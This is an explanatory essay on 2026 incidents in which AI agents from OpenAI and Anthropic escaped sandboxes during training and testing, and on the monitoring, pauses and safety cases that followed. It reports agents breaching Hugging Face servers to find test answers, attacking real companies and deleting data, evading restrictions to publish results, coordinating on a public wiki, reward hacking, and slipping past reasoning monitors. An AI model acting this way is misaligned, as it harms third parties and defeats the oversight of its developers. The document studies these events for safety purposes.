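In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they regained access to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and broke in. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The Decoder reports that the models also used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services, and that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers.

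The pattern of the attack suggests a learned strategy more than chance. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they had read published code for the test and inferred that the answer alone would not count. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check how agents had reached the answer, so the intrusion gained them nothing. Seeking answers outside the task was not new, although the choice of Hugging Face as a target may have been.

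Some agents left the message board and, in their reasoning, called the others' behaviour unethical. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently, using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It warned that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that it had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents because the transcripts were so long.

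Anthropic's breaches differ in one respect, because nobody had closed the way out. Its models were taking security tests built by an outside partner, and their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth from January 2026. Anthropic describes them in its alignment assessment:

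- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped once its reasoning recognised that they were real.
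- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task.

These incidents were rare. In its first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. An agent that misbehaved this rarely would satisfy almost any limit on average cost, including the one in Safety Gym.

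The incidents were not flukes, however. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Even the internal model that stopped its attack may have done so by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

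Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the disposition. It found that its models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, for example by treating the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic also found this bias in transcripts of RL training, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have taught it directly.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported an experiment that supports a less direct link. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several released models, did nothing as severe. Rewarded cheating can therefore produce the kind of recklessness seen in July. The experiment doesn't show that it did so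 in Mythos 5, and Anthropic offers it only as a partial explanation.

Similar incidents also occurred in outside testing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened a connection between a test environment and the public internet during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The setup didn't work, and nobody found evidence that it had affected third parties.

### The model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

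On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about another model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to this model. After seeing unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed, the company paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited use.

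OpenAI's most detailed example comes from an internal evaluation, so it belongs with the testing cases. The model had instructions to report its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. It spent an hour getting past its restrictions and then posted the results to a public code repository, because the project's own instructions said to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The only apparent harm was that OpenAI lost control over its own result.

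Incidents closer to ordinary use are less dramatic. When OpenAI replayed some of its internal sessions with new safeguards, the model still tried to enter other employees' machines for no good reason. It also issued a command that could have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged the cases its safeguards missed to be low severity.

The new model's persistence probably came from training on long tasks, since earlier models had given up when they met a barrier. But training may not have rewarded breaking out. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well as a session went on, and forgetting an instruction would produce some of the same behaviour. Training the model to remember instructions kept it within bounds for longer. OpenAI doesn't separate the two causes in its account.

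### How the incidents came to light

Sources differ on whether one more incident happened during training or testing. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents exchanged test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says this was probably internal testing, while Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes models in training. If the agents were in training, a shared answer could have earned reward and strengthened the habit of sharing answers.

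| Incident | Stage | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| ROME's network activity and mining | Training | The developers, through firewall alerts |
| Notes between OpenAI agents, May 2026 | Training | An OpenAI team, in late May |
| Government websites | Training | OpenAI, which disclosed them in September |
| Limited internet access, September 2026 | Training | OpenAI, which paused training |
| Posts on the German wiki | Disputed | Outside researchers made it public |
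| Hugging Face breach | Testing | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later |
| Anthropic's four breaches | Testing | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts |
| Long-running internal model | Use, with one main example from testing | OpenAI, through monitoring |

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. The team that noticed the message board in late May did not make its significance clear to the people who later handled the security alerts. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from a test run, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Anthropic began its own search only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

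Constrained RL needs a timely and accurate cost signal, which Safety Gym supplied. In 2026 the developers often learned of a violation weeks after the episode had ended, and no algorithm could have kept the cost below a limit when nobody was measuring it.

The public record is also incomplete. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki incident, which it treated as misalignment instead of a security incident. In a letter to the company, US senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents "have been happening for a while". The employee's claim is second-hand, but it is consistent with the May events, which became public only in August.

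### Pauses in training

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the breach and early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to strengthen isolation and extend monitoring to all RL training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

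OpenAI's monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destruction. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within a further 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. It also estimates that the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

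The September pause came after an agent had got out despite those measures. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It said that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, gives a fuller description and sets out a policy of training in an offline world. The day before it was published, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the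 reviewers have not verified this.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). For its cybersecurity tests, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It altered the version used in RL so that training would not reward models for evading it. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

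Anthropic had already intervened twice to change what its models were learning. In February it noticed that a model in training was adding notes to an imaginary reviewer and excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and restarted from a version that had not yet learned these habits. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as rewarding cheating or setting impossible tasks. Restoring an earlier version can remove bad behaviour a model has learned, but it can't recover a file that an agent has already published.

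### How the repairs compare with the 2016 approaches

Most of these measures match approaches on the 2016 list. Training in an offline world is simulated exploration, and a sandbox is a form of bounded exploration. OpenAI's sandboxes were not properly bounded, because they contained a service through which an agent could get out. The company's new design surrounds the agent with several independent layers, in case any one of them fails.

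Anthropic's blocking classifier acts as the trusted overseer, checking actions before they take effect. OpenAI's alerts rely on people, as did the proposal to have agents ask a human, but a monitor alerts the person instead of the agent having to ask. The agent may already have acted by the time the person steps in. Both approaches depend on a monitor that the agent can't mislead. On the Mythos 5 transcript, a monitor that Anthropic tested for reading models' reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

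OpenAI is also extending graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. Plaut's experiments with quitting gave some reason to expect this to work, and the 198 unsolved tasks show why it matters. But the graders must distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, because rewarding models for stopping on tasks that are merely hard will teach them to give up.

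OpenAI is separately adding reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during RL. As described, this resembles putting a penalty in the reward, which Ray and colleagues argued against in 2019. The company also plans to set severity thresholds at which staff must contain a problem, correct it during training, or correct it before the next run. These are closer to a constraint because no amount of task reward can offset them, although staff, not the training algorithm, enforce them.

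### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that operators make in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

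For a run like the one that went wrong in September, a developer might claim that no agent can reach the internet. The evidence could include a check of every connection, the results of a deliberate attempt to break out, and proof that staff can halt the run in time. An independent reviewer could ask what happens if one of those checks is wrong. The reviewer can't answer that from a count of past violations, because a run with no recorded violations may have been poorly monitored.

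Achiam had pointed to the same engineering practices in his 2021 thesis. OpenAI now treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make rigorous, because new abilities appear as models grow. For example, a safety case written in April, before OpenAI's own May incidents, could have listed internet access as a hazard and still omitted agents leaving notes for one another.

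The problem has returned without the vocabulary of 2016. Four posts in which the two companies explain their changes (OpenAI's of 20 July, 18 August and 26 August, and Anthropic's of 31 August) do not use the phrase "safe exploration" or mention constrained RL. They discuss containment, monitoring, alignment and reward hacking. OpenAI's post of 26 August cites as a precedent the boat-racing agent from a decade earlier, an example of reward hacking, and does not mention Safety Gym.
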